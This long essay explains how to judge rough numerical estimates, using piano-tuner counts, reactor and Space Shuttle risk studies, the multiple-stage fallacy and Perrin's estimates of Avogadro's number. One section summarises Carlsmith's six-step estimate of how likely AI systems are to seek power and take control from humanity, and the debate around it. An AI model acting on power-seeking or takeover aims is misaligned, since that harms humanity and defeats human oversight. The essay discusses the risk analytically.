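People can learn something by multiplying their own guesses, although a perfectly consistent reasoner would not. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out this difference in the 1970s, and he used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thought alone. In chess, for example, the position already determines who would win with perfect play, but a player's opinion of who is winning changes as they work through the moves.

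The formula for correlated errors also applies when the two spreads are reversed, so that the reader's gut feeling has a spread of 6 and the product of their guesses has a spread of 3. If the correlation stays at 0.5, the formula gives the calculation a weight of 1. The gut feeling is then equivalent to the calculation with noise added, so the reader should ignore it and adopt the calculation.

Whether people should adopt their own calculation or ignore it depends on whether they can estimate its parts more accurately than the whole. In experiments, they usually could when the quantity was very large, but often couldn't when it was small.

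Karnofsky writes in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness calculations had probably helped more by making the staff clarify and debate their views than by showing that some charities were better than others. Clarifying and debating views mainly helps the people who do the calculation, and it can't correct a false belief that underlies all their guesses.

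### Would the answer have been different?

Few people can put a number on the correlation between their prior and an estimate. It is often easier to ask whether the estimate would have come out differently if the truth had been different. If it would have come out the same, the estimate is not evidence about the truth, however careful it is.

Econlib (2011) applied this test to flying saucers. The fact that many embarrassing people believe in them is evidence against aliens only if the presence of aliens would somehow make such believers rarer. One commenter replied that the believers are still a reason to distrust reports of sightings, since the witnesses are probably believers. Both points can be right. The existence of these believers isn't direct evidence about aliens, but it makes each report less reliable, which is like increasing the spread of an estimate.

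Fermi's estimate of the Trinity explosion passes the test. A bigger explosion would have pushed his scraps of paper further and led him to a higher number. His assumption about the energy left in the blast wave made the estimate less accurate, but it still depended on the size of the explosion.

Published values for the fraction of habitable planets where life starts are much weaker evidence. The scientists who proposed them had not examined any habitable planet other than Earth, so they would probably have written much the same papers whether life was common in the galaxy or existed only here.

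Most estimates fall between these cases, and it helps to apply the test to each factor. If Chicago had ten times as many piano tuners, its population would be the same. What would have to differ is how many pianos people own, how often they have them tuned or how many a tuner services. NASA's estimate can therefore distinguish a city of 150 tuners from a city of 1,500 only if its values for those factors would change with the facts.

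When an estimate's spread is known, the test can be done numerically by comparing how likely the estimate would be under two different true values. If the spread is 1, an estimate of 10³⁶ is about 66 million times more likely when the true value is 10³⁶ than when it is 10³⁰. If the spread is 3, it is about 7 times more likely. If the spread is 6, it is only 1.6 times more likely, so the estimate is weak evidence for one value over the other, even though they differ by a factor of a million.

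### Bounds and decision lines

An estimate too rough to establish a quantity's value can still settle a decision. Whether it does depends on how far the estimate is from the value at which the decision would change, compared with the estimate's spread.

Suppose a promoter wants to invite every piano tuner in Chicago to a hall with 2,000 seats. NASA estimates that there are 150 tuners. Suppose that estimate has a spread of 0.5, or a factor of about 3. The promoter can't tell whether to expect 50 people or 450. But 2,000 is more than two spreads above 150, so on this estimate alone, the chance that the hall is too small is only about 1 percent. If the true spread is twice as large, the chance rises to 13 percent, and the promoter might want better evidence.

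The same reasoning applies to much wider spreads. An estimate of 10³⁶ with a spread of 6 can't show whether the quantity is above 10³³, because that line is only half a spread away. For a reader with hardly any prior opinion, it is good evidence that the quantity is above 10¹⁸, which is three spreads away. But this second conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the error distribution, since large errors are more common than a bell curve implies.

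A bound can do better because it replaces a guessed factor with the highest or lowest value the factor could have. The promoter doesn't know how many of the city's 750,000 families own a piano, but suppose they all did and each had it tuned twice a year. At 800 tunings per tuner, the lower of the two workloads guessed earlier, the city would need 1,875 tuners, who would still fit in the hall. The bound could fail if tuners typically did fewer than 750 tunings a year, but the promoter can check that by phoning a few of them, which is much less work than surveying the city's pianos.

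Bounds affect beliefs differently from ordinary estimates. If the reader whose prior is centred on 10³⁰ learns for certain that the quantity is below 10³³, their median falls only slightly, to 10^29.4, but the probability they assign to the quantity being below the line rises from 84 to 100 percent. To settle the matter by itself, a bound must fall on the right side of the line. A ceiling of 10⁴⁵ would leave this reader's belief almost unchanged, because they already considered higher values practically impossible.

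### Are made-up numbers better than none?

People who accept all of this still disagree about whether to make very uncertain estimates and what to do with the results. Scott Alexander defended made-up statistics in a 2013 post on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He argued that people also make errors when they rely on intuition, and that these are often larger. In one experiment, people offered about the same amount of money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. A very rough calculation would have accounted for the hundredfold difference.

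Alexander's best example is a standard problem about breast-cancer screening. In the usual version, 1 percent of the women screened have cancer. The test detects 80 percent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8 percent chance of having cancer, but most doctors put it at around 80 percent. Alexander argues that a doctor who has forgotten how common the disease is should make up a figure and do the calculation, as long as the guess is off by less than a factor of ten.

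The calculations support his claim, but only narrowly at the limit. A doctor who guesses that 10 percent of the women have cancer will get an answer of 48 percent, which is 6 times too high, while a guess of 0.1 percent gives 0.8 percent, about 9 times too low. The intuitive answer is about 10 times too high, so a worse guess about how common the disease is could easily produce a larger error than intuition does.

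Alexander's condition, like the weighting formula, therefore compares two spreads. Made-up numbers help when the calculation is less uncertain than the judgment it would replace. In the screening problem, the doctor guesses one factor and knows the others, but one commenter warned that multiplying ten or twenty guesses could give a worse answer than guessing the result directly. Alexander also wants to keep intuition, because it is better at protecting people from arguments that end with giving all their money to a cult.

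Other commenters worried that an audience could mistake a made-up number for a measured one. Someone who hears that a computer has a 0.05 chance of breaking down this month may assume the figure came from a manual, whereas "a fairly small chance" makes the speaker's ignorance obvious. Alexander agreed that people should label made-up numbers. Another suggestion was to make up the numbers more than once and distrust the answer if it changes too much.

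### Limiting what one estimate can do

Karnofsky's 2014 post recommends a different protection, cluster thinking, which looks at a decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of the uncertain ones. He contrasts it with sequence thinking, which puts everything into one chain of reasoning and accepts the result. For a cluster thinker, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another carries no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times better.

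He illustrates this with a charity that vaccinates children and a charity whose research might help people settle in space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each, then discounts the vaccine estimate by 50 percent twice and the space estimate by 95, 75, 80 and 95 percent. Together, these discounts shrink the space estimate 2,000 times as much as the vaccine estimate. Despite this apparent caution, the space charity ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, and a guess about how many people might someday live in space can easily make it that much higher. A cluster thinker would count the calculation as one point for the space charity and then notice that expert opinion, the quality of the organization and the record of similar charities all favour vaccines.

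The weighting formula supports only part of this. If the spread is fixed, an estimate of 100,000 times should move a belief by five times as many orders of magnitude as an estimate of 10 times. A limit on that movement makes sense if extreme estimates are a sign of large errors, as they are when the spread is unknown.

Such a limit can also suppress true conclusions. Karnofsky admits that he was slow to accept several ideas he now considers extremely important, including that the same amount of aid does much more good in poor countries. These ideas seemed to him like naive chains of logic, and he underestimated the amount of research behind them. He therefore uses sequence thinking to find and develop ideas, and usually cluster thinking to choose between actions.

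Cluster thinking is also of limited help in estimating a quantity. Karnofsky claims that it leads to better decisions, not more accurate beliefs. In his example, the donor chooses vaccines without forming any opinion about how likely people are to settle in space.

### The case for not publishing

Some people would keep very uncertain numbers private. In 2015 a market analyst had to forecast how much carbon fibre the car industry would use in 2025, and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than 1,000. The analyst persuaded the firm that no single figure would help anyone make a decision. The firm's report explained why and included a flowchart of possible developments, with advice on how to respond to each. The analyst still thinks such calculations can be useful in private to people who understand their limits, but that it is a mistake to publish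 a number that needs so many caveats. Critics later made similar complaints about a published forecast of human-level AI.

Three orders of magnitude is a poor general cutoff. If the analyst's answers covered a 90 percent range, their spread was about 0.9 orders of magnitude. That was too wide for planning a factory, but a reader whose prior had a spread of 3 would give such an estimate a weight of 0.92. It could also settle any decision whose threshold was several orders of magnitude away from the estimate. We can't tell from the width of a range whether the number is worth publishing unless we also know what readers believed before and what they have to decide.

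The analyst's point about how people use numbers is stronger. Readers remember and repeat a central value more easily than the range around it, and an estimate of 10³⁶ with a spread of 6 does the most harm when it circulates as "10³⁶". Estimators can make this less likely by giving the range first and saying which decisions it could or couldn't settle. They should also say which factors they guessed and what they based the guesses on, so that readers can tell whether the estimate relies on information that the readers had already taken into account.

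## When the formula itself is wrong

A range on a factor allows only for error in that factor's value. The square-root rule and the simulations that do the same job use the same formula throughout. If that formula is wrong, the true answer can lie far outside the range for the product even when every factor is within its own range.

Better numbers can't fix a structural error in the formula. NASA's calculation of Chicago's piano tuners, for example, counts pianos in family homes but omits those in schools, churches and concert halls, and a better figure for the share of families with a piano wouldn't change that. An estimator can also combine good numbers wrongly. Applying NASA's "one in five" to people instead of families would give 600,000 pianos and 600 tuners, four times NASA's answer. An undefined factor, such as the share of pianists who are serious, is also a structural error.

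Experts make such errors even when a great deal depends on the answer. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) collects several cases. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because a contractor's program used imperial units and NASA's software used metric ones. In March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers had left out the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient that supplied most of the energy.

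Lord Kelvin's error was harder to avoid. He used the Earth's temperature and the flow of heat through it to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. The true age is about 4.5 billion years, more than a hundred times his upper figure. His formula had no term for heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered, so estimating the other terms more carefully would not have corrected his answer.

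### A risk of one in a billion

Structural error matters most when a calculation ends in a very small probability. The calculated figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is a catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, Ord and colleagues write

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the upright bar means "given that". Suppose a report calculates a risk of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

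P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The reader should put the risk at about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9 percent of it comes from the possible flaw. With the same two judgments about flaws, other calculated risks give these results:

| Calculated risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw | Share due to the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
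| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in a million | Practically all |

The figure in the last row is real. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was less than 10⁻⁴⁰. On these assumptions, that is no more reassuring than an estimate of one in a billion.

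Neither of the reader's own numbers has been measured. Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw from how often journals retract papers. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of their papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher.

The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is harder to judge. It should be close to the reader's prior, since they no longer have the argument to go on. If they had always put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, the same formula gives a total of only 2 × 10⁻⁹. The formula therefore establishes that the report can't bring the risk down to one in a billion for a reader who started out worried, not that the risk is one in a million.

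The safety case for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, did contain a flaw. Physicists had calculated that the chance of the collider producing a clump of "strange matter" that would consume the Earth was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out the flaw after the collider had run for five years. The safety case counted the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence, but nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Their repaired argument gave a risk below 10⁻¹² per year, so correcting the flaw did not reveal a danger.

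A flaw could just as well mean that the calculated risk is too high, but a risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it could rise by far more. Ord and colleagues also accept that their own argument might be flawed. If a reader gives their argument only a 10 percent chance of being right, and otherwise believes the report, the risk is still about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

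The same reasoning applies to quantities. Suppose an estimate of 10³⁶ has a spread of one order of magnitude if its formula is right and six if it is wrong, and there is a 10 percent chance that it is wrong. Allowing for that chance raises the probability that the true value is more than three orders of magnitude away from 0.3 percent to 6 percent. Doubling the stated spread, a fair correction for ordinary overconfidence, would assign more than enough probability to misses of that size. But it would put the chance of missing by ten or more orders of magnitude at less than one in a million, when in this example it is about one in a hundred.

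### When every factor is a probability

Most factors can raise or lower a product, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so each step added to a chain of probabilities either lowers the result or leaves it unchanged. Ten steps at 80 percent each give 11 percent, and twenty give 1 percent.

Multiplying 80 percent for each step is correct if every step has to happen and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. But the estimator chooses how many steps to list. Someone who splits an 80 percent step into two halves should give each half about 89 percent. If they give each half 80 percent, the chance of the whole step falls to 64 percent, even though only the description has changed.

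Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver published in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, multiplied their probabilities, and arrived at a 2 percent chance. Trump won the nomination the following year. The six probabilities average about 52 percent, and assuming roughly even odds at each stage sounds modest.

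*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes a passage by Yudkowsky, who thinks such estimates go wrong in three ways. The first he lists is multiplying the wrong probabilities. Each one should be the chance of passing a stage given that the candidate has passed all the earlier ones. For example, a candidate might be equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong candidate passes each of six stages with 90 percent probability, and a weak one with 10 percent. Before the first stage, the chance of passing any given stage is 50 percent, and multiplying the six chances gives 1.6 percent. The right answer is 27 percent, because a candidate who has passed the first stage is probably strong. That raises the chance of passing the second stage to 82 percent, and each later stage to about 90 percent.

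Estimators also treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it, and they avoid high probabilities for fear of sounding overconfident. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of late March 2016, when prediction markets gave Trump about a 75 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. That corresponds to roughly an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of then surviving the convention. A forecaster who won't assign probabilities that high can push the estimate for anything towards zero by adding stages. If ten steps each have a true chance of 95 percent, the result should be about 60 percent, but a cautious forecaster who assigns 85 percent to each will get about 20 percent.

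Silver's forecast is weaker evidence for the fallacy than it looks, because Yudkowsky picked it out after it had failed, and events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. The rule for multiplying probabilities is a theorem, so a critic has to show which number doesn't take the earlier steps into account or which stage is optional. Calling the estimate a multiple-stage fallacy doesn't show either. The same method can also inflate a probability. Someone who lists five things that must all go right to avoid a disaster, and gives each an 80 percent chance, will conclude that disaster has a 67 percent chance.

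### Six steps to a catastrophe

The dispute became practical with an estimate of the risk from AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2022), then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it is that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. He divided the question into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
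|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
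| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

The summary *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* records that Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent about a year later. Small increases in the factors are enough to bring the product to 10 percent, for example from 40 to 46 percent for two of them, from 65 to 75 percent for two others, and from 80 to 92 percent for a fifth. Nobody can tell a 40 percent chance from a 46 percent chance on questions like these, so the estimate of 5 percent is little evidence against 10 percent. Carlsmith's own low and high figures for the factors gave totals from about 1 percent to about 40 percent.

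In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but called that number much too low. They disagree partly about which outcome depends on a long list of conditions. Carlsmith lists what has to happen for a catastrophe, but Soares thinks catastrophe is the likely result unless a good deal goes right, so he applies the list to survival instead.

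Carlsmith had tried to test for this kind of bias. He restated the argument in three steps and again got about 5 percent, but he doubted that this was a strong test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists separately whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems, which Carlsmith includes in his description of the systems in the first step. Anyone who added that item to his table without raising the first step's 65 percent would be counting it twice.

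The best argument for explicit steps is that they give critics something definite to correct. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked Carlsmith's reviewers for rough probabilities, on the grounds that even these are better than words like "plausible". Two people who both call a catastrophe plausible may have probabilities in mind that differ by a factor of ten without knowing it. If they give probabilities for the same six steps, they can see whether they disagree about how hard AI is to control or about when it can be built.

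### Reactors

In the 1970s, nuclear engineers estimated how often reactors would have serious accidents by multiplying long chains of probabilities, and reactors have now run for half a century since. In 1975 the United States had about 50 commercial reactors. None had suffered a core melt, the accident in which the fuel overheats and can release large amounts of radioactivity, so nobody could measure how often it happened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the rate. A team of about 60 people under Norman Rasmussen of MIT traced what could follow from an initial fault such as a burst pipe, and how each safety system could fail. They multiplied the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators along each path to a core melt, then added the results for all the paths. The total was one core melt per reactor every 20,000 years, give or take a factor of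 5.

The team conceded that it couldn't prove its list of accidents was complete, but thought it probably hadn't missed one that would change the overall risk much. The commission later asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reported in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty.

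A formula that multiplies failure rates together can be wrong because of common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several parts at once. Suppose a reactor has four backup pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 100 million times. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops all four, such as a fire or a loss of power, they fail together about once in 1,000 times. The first estimate is too low by a factor of 100,000, even though it uses the correct failure rate for each pump. In 2011 a single tsunami knocked out most of the backup power at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

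Rasmussen's team had a separate model for common causes, but Lewis and colleagues thought it inadequate. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by operators added as little risk as the team claimed. Other omissions made the risk look too high, such as giving no credit for operators who improvise during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Because a missing factor can push an estimate in either direction, the reviewers criticized the range but not the central figure.

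The nuclear industry disputed how badly the study had understated its uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high, but also that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. An industry report that *WASH-1400* (1981) cites, in a comparison of the study with operating experience, concluded that the team had perhaps understated the uncertainty, but not necessarily "greatly".

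In January 1979 the commission responded to the review in its *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report*. It no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable, according to a passage that the anti-nuclear group WISE International quotes. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

That accident doesn't show that the range was too narrow. About 100 American reactors running for four decades make some 4,000 reactor-years, and Three Mile Island is the only core melt among them. We would expect 0.2 melts in that time at the study's central rate, and one at the upper end of its range. We can't tell from one accident which rate is right, particularly since the industry changed its plants and training afterwards. The criticism of the range still rests on the faults Lewis and colleagues found in the method.

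They nevertheless recommended that the commission use the method more. The method was good at showing which accidents mattered most, even where its absolute probabilities were poor. In one common type of reactor, the largest contribution to the risk of a core melt came from a check valve problem, which engineers had dealt with in the affected plants by 1978. An error that inflates the probability of every accident path by the same factor doesn't change their ranking, so the ranking can be useful even when the total is wrong.

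### The Space Shuttle

After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports answers from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher risks, and managers gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

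The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. If the managers had been right about the risk, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been 39 percent. Near the end of the programme, NASA used a more complete risk model to estimate the risk of the early flights at roughly 1 in 10, so even the engineers may have been too optimistic about those years.

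The managers wrongly left out the most relevant evidence, the flight record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fair for a mature design and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle used two such rockets. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

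Feynman found a similar fault in a formula for the rubber booster-rocket seals whose failure destroyed *Challenger*. Hot gas had eroded the seals on earlier flights, and engineers had fitted a curve relating the damage to the heat. The measured damage could be twice or half what the curve predicted, and the strength of the gas jet depended on holes in the putty that nobody could foresee. "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" he wrote. The designers had never intended the seals to erode, so any erosion meant something was happening that the engineers didn't understand. Officials instead noted that the damage had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and called this a safety factor of three.

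Feynman said his own review was incomplete too. It covered the boosters, the main engines and the electronics, but not the external fuel tank or the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. *Columbia* was lost because foam from the tank broke off and damaged the orbiter's wing.

### When a model's output is a probability

Modellers often run a simulation thousands of times and report how often something happens as its probability. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, object that this frequency describes the model, and describes the world only if the model is good enough for the purpose, which the simulation can't show. They call an important event that the model can't produce a "Big Surprise". A new kind of AI that made a forecast's formula irrelevant would be one. More runs can't reveal the chance of such an event, because every run leaves it out.

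Thompson and Smith describe two ways to deal with this problem. In what they call weather-like tasks, forecasters issue many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, so they can measure how often their stated probabilities are right. In climate-like tasks, modellers have no such record, so they have to judge how far to trust their model and publish that judgment with the result. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has done this. Its climate models gave a 90 percent range for global temperature in 2100, but Thompson and Smith point out that its experts thought the true value had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. On a bell curve, that makes the spread 1.7 times as large as the models implied.

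If neither way is possible, Thompson and Smith would set the model aside, even if it is the best available. This advice is hard to follow when somebody has to decide. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the warnings before the *Challenger* launch with today's warnings about AI, argues that doing nothing is also a choice. Decision-makers have to work with rough probabilities from experts because they have nothing better. If they discard the model, they still act on some belief about the risk, and that belief may be less accurate than the model and harder for others to examine.

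The second way out also depends on an unmeasured factor. The panel's two-thirds figure was a judgment by scientists who had worked on the models, and experts tend to understate their own uncertainty. A rough allowance for surprises is still better than none, since presenting the 90 percent range without comment implies that the models have no structural errors.

One of Thompson and Smith's arguments applies less well to Fermi estimates. They show that in a chaotic system such as the weather, a slight error in the equations can grow until the forecast is worthless. A product of five factors does not amplify errors this way. If it omits a factor of 1.1, the answer is only about 9 percent too low. A Fermi estimate can be badly wrong if the omitted factor is large, or if the estimate projects growth and compounds the error every year.

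The line between the two kinds of task isn't fixed either. Nobody can score a single estimate of a rare disaster, but the formula behind it often predicts more common events too, and Ord and colleagues suggest checking those predictions first. For example, a model of reactor accidents implies how often pumps will fail and pipes will leak, and operators see enough of both to check those rates.

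## When separate estimates agree

Estimating the same quantity with a different formula can expose an error that rechecking the first formula would never reveal. If the two results agree, either both are roughly right or both are wrong by about the same amount. The less likely the second explanation is, the more strongly the agreement supports the estimates.

The best-known case concerns whether atoms exist. Scientists still disagreed about this in 1900, because nobody could observe an atom or a molecule. In *Atoms* (1913), the French physicist Jean Perrin listed thirteen ways to calculate Avogadro's number, N, which is the number of molecules in a mole of a substance (for water, 18 grams). The results ran from 60 × 10²² to 75 × 10²². Eight of the thirteen were:

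| What the physicists measured | N, in units of 10²² |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| How suspended grains thin out with height | 68.3 |
| Diffusion of suspended grains | 69 |
| Spectrum of light from a hot enclosure | 64 |
| Electric charge on tiny spheres in a gas | 68 |
| Helium produced by radioactive decay | 64 |
| Rate at which radium disappears | 71 |
| Energy that radium gives off | 60 |

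The modern value is 60.2.

### Two routes to the same number

Perrin's own method treated microscopic grains in water as giant molecules. Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion scatters them, and he expected the grains to thin out in the same way. He counted them at two levels and calculated

N = R × T × ln(n₁/n₂) / (w × h)

where n₁ and n₂ are the counts at the lower and upper levels, h is the height between them, w is the weight of one grain in water, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. By October 1908 he had taken 16,000 readings on grains of several sizes, according to Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, and they gave 70.5 × 10²².

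The calculation from radium involves no grains, water or gravity. A gram of radium emits 3.4 × 10¹⁰ particles per second and a mole of it weighs 226.5 grams, so a mole emits 7.7 × 10¹² particles per second. Other measurements showed that a fraction 1.09 × 10⁻¹¹ of the atoms decays each second. If each decaying atom emits one particle, dividing the number of particles a mole emits per second by this fraction gives 71 × 10²² atoms per mole.

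If there were no molecules, N would be meaningless in both formulas, and nothing would make the two values match. Perrin pointed out that combining two of his equations eliminates N. One could then use the brightness of the yellow light in a furnace of molten iron to predict how fast grains a thousandth of a millimetre across diffuse in water. Without molecules, it is hard to see why these quantities should be related.

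A calculation with invented numbers shows roughly how surprising the agreement would be if molecules did not exist. Suppose each method would then give a number equally likely to fall anywhere within four orders of magnitude. The chance that two methods agree as closely as Perrin's did, within a factor of 1.25, is about 5 percent. For three methods it is about 1 in 580, and for four about 1 in 18,000. Someone who had put the chance that molecules exist at only 1 in 1,000, and who thought the methods were certain to agree if molecules existed, should raise that chance to 37 percent after three methods agree and 95 percent after four.

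Those figures assume that the methods could not have gone wrong together. Coko gives two reasons physicists thought this was fair. The methods relied on different theories, so a mistake in the theory of radiation could not affect a count of grains. Most of the researchers also worked at the same time without knowing each other's results, and Perrin remarked that this was lucky, because nobody could have adjusted their figures to match. The estimates agreed less closely at that stage than in the later table. In 1908, measurements of the electron's charge at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge put N anywhere from 43 to 96 × 10²².

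Philosophers disagree about what the agreement established. Robert Hudson thinks Perrin already trusted his grain method and used it to test the others, which would make his case one good measurement and a series of checks. Bas van Fraassen thinks Perrin gave N a basis in experiment but did not prove that molecules exist. Coko replies that no single method could have settled the matter, because each depended on assumptions that were themselves in doubt. The agreement supported those assumptions as well as the value of N.

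### How many independent estimates?

Perrin's thirteen methods were not fully independent. The calculations from radium's disappearance and from its energy both multiply by the same 3.4 × 10¹⁰ particles per second, so an error in that count would shift both in the same direction. His own methods relied on the size of his grains, and an error in that measurement could cause the same problem.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of estimates with correlated errors is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If n estimates have the same spread and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, then

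variance of the average = spread² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With independent errors the variance would be the squared spread divided by the number of estimates, so the correlated ones are worth

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Correlation | 2 estimates | 5 estimates | 20 estimates | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
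| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

When estimates have a correlation of 0.5, half of each one's variance is common to all of them. Averaging reduces only the other half, so five estimates are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 2.

A sixth estimate of the same kind would raise the effective number from 1.67 to 1.71. A sixth estimate whose errors were independent of the first five would raise it to 2.67, a gain about twenty times as large. Someone with five similar estimates should therefore look for a different method, even a somewhat less precise one, before asking another person to repeat the old one. The average can be weighed against a prior like any single estimate, as long as its spread allows for the correlation.

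Correlated errors also make estimates look more accurate than they are, because people tend to judge accuracy by how closely the estimates agree. Suppose five estimates each have a spread of 1 order of magnitude, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The estimates will typically scatter around their own average by 0.32 orders of magnitude. Someone who assumed the errors were independent would divide 0.32 by √5 and give the average a spread of 0.14, when its true spread is 0.96.

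Something similar happened with Perrin's values. Their average is 66.0 × 10²², with a standard deviation of 1.2 × 10²² if the thirteen values are treated as independent readings. The modern value is nearly 6 × 10²² lower. Eleven of the thirteen are too high, which would happen only about 1 percent of the time if each were equally likely to err either way. The agreement was excellent evidence that molecules exist, since even three or four separate methods would have been enough for that, but it made Avogadro's number seem more precisely known than it was.

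### Where shared errors come from

Two estimates may share a guessed factor. NASA and Outlook Business both assumed that Chicagoans have each piano tuned once a year. If the true figure is twice a year, both estimates are too low by half, and comparing them cannot reveal the error.

Careful measurements can also agree with each other and share an error. Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by timing drops of oil. As Millikan (1913) noted in *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant*, his readings agreed so well that any sizeable error had to be in the constants of his formula. His value was about 0.6 percent too low, mainly because he used an inaccurate figure for the viscosity of air. Timing more drops would not have corrected this, since every calculation used that figure.

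People who guess different factors may still have learned from the same literature. *Combining Overlapping Information*, a paper on how to pool expert opinions, treats experts as dependent when they share information. Ten specialists who have all read the same three papers may together provide little more information than those papers do.

Knowing the expected answer can also produce agreement. Albert Einstein had calculated Avogadro's number in his doctoral dissertation, and after correcting a mistake in the theory he got 65.6 × 10²², close to the values from gases and radiation. The Einstein Papers' *Dissertation on Molecular Dimensions* records that Jacques Bancelin then continued his measurements and got results closer to the theory. Bancelin may have improved his technique. But people check surprising results harder than expected ones, so a match is weaker evidence if the person who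 got it already knew the expected answer.

We usually can't measure r, the correlation between estimates of an uncheckable quantity, so it is an unmeasured factor too. Trying a few values is still useful. If a conclusion needs five estimates to count as more than three independent ones, it fails when r is above about 0.17, and few sets of guesses by people in the same field could have a correlation that low.

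### Averaging readings and spreading belief

Suppose two people independently estimate how many Chicagoans practise the piano every day. One says 10,000 and the other says 100, each with a spread of 1 on a logarithmic scale. Both are estimating the same quantity, so it makes sense to average them. On the logarithmic scale the average is 1,000, with a spread of 1/√2, or 0.71. More independent estimates would narrow the spread further.

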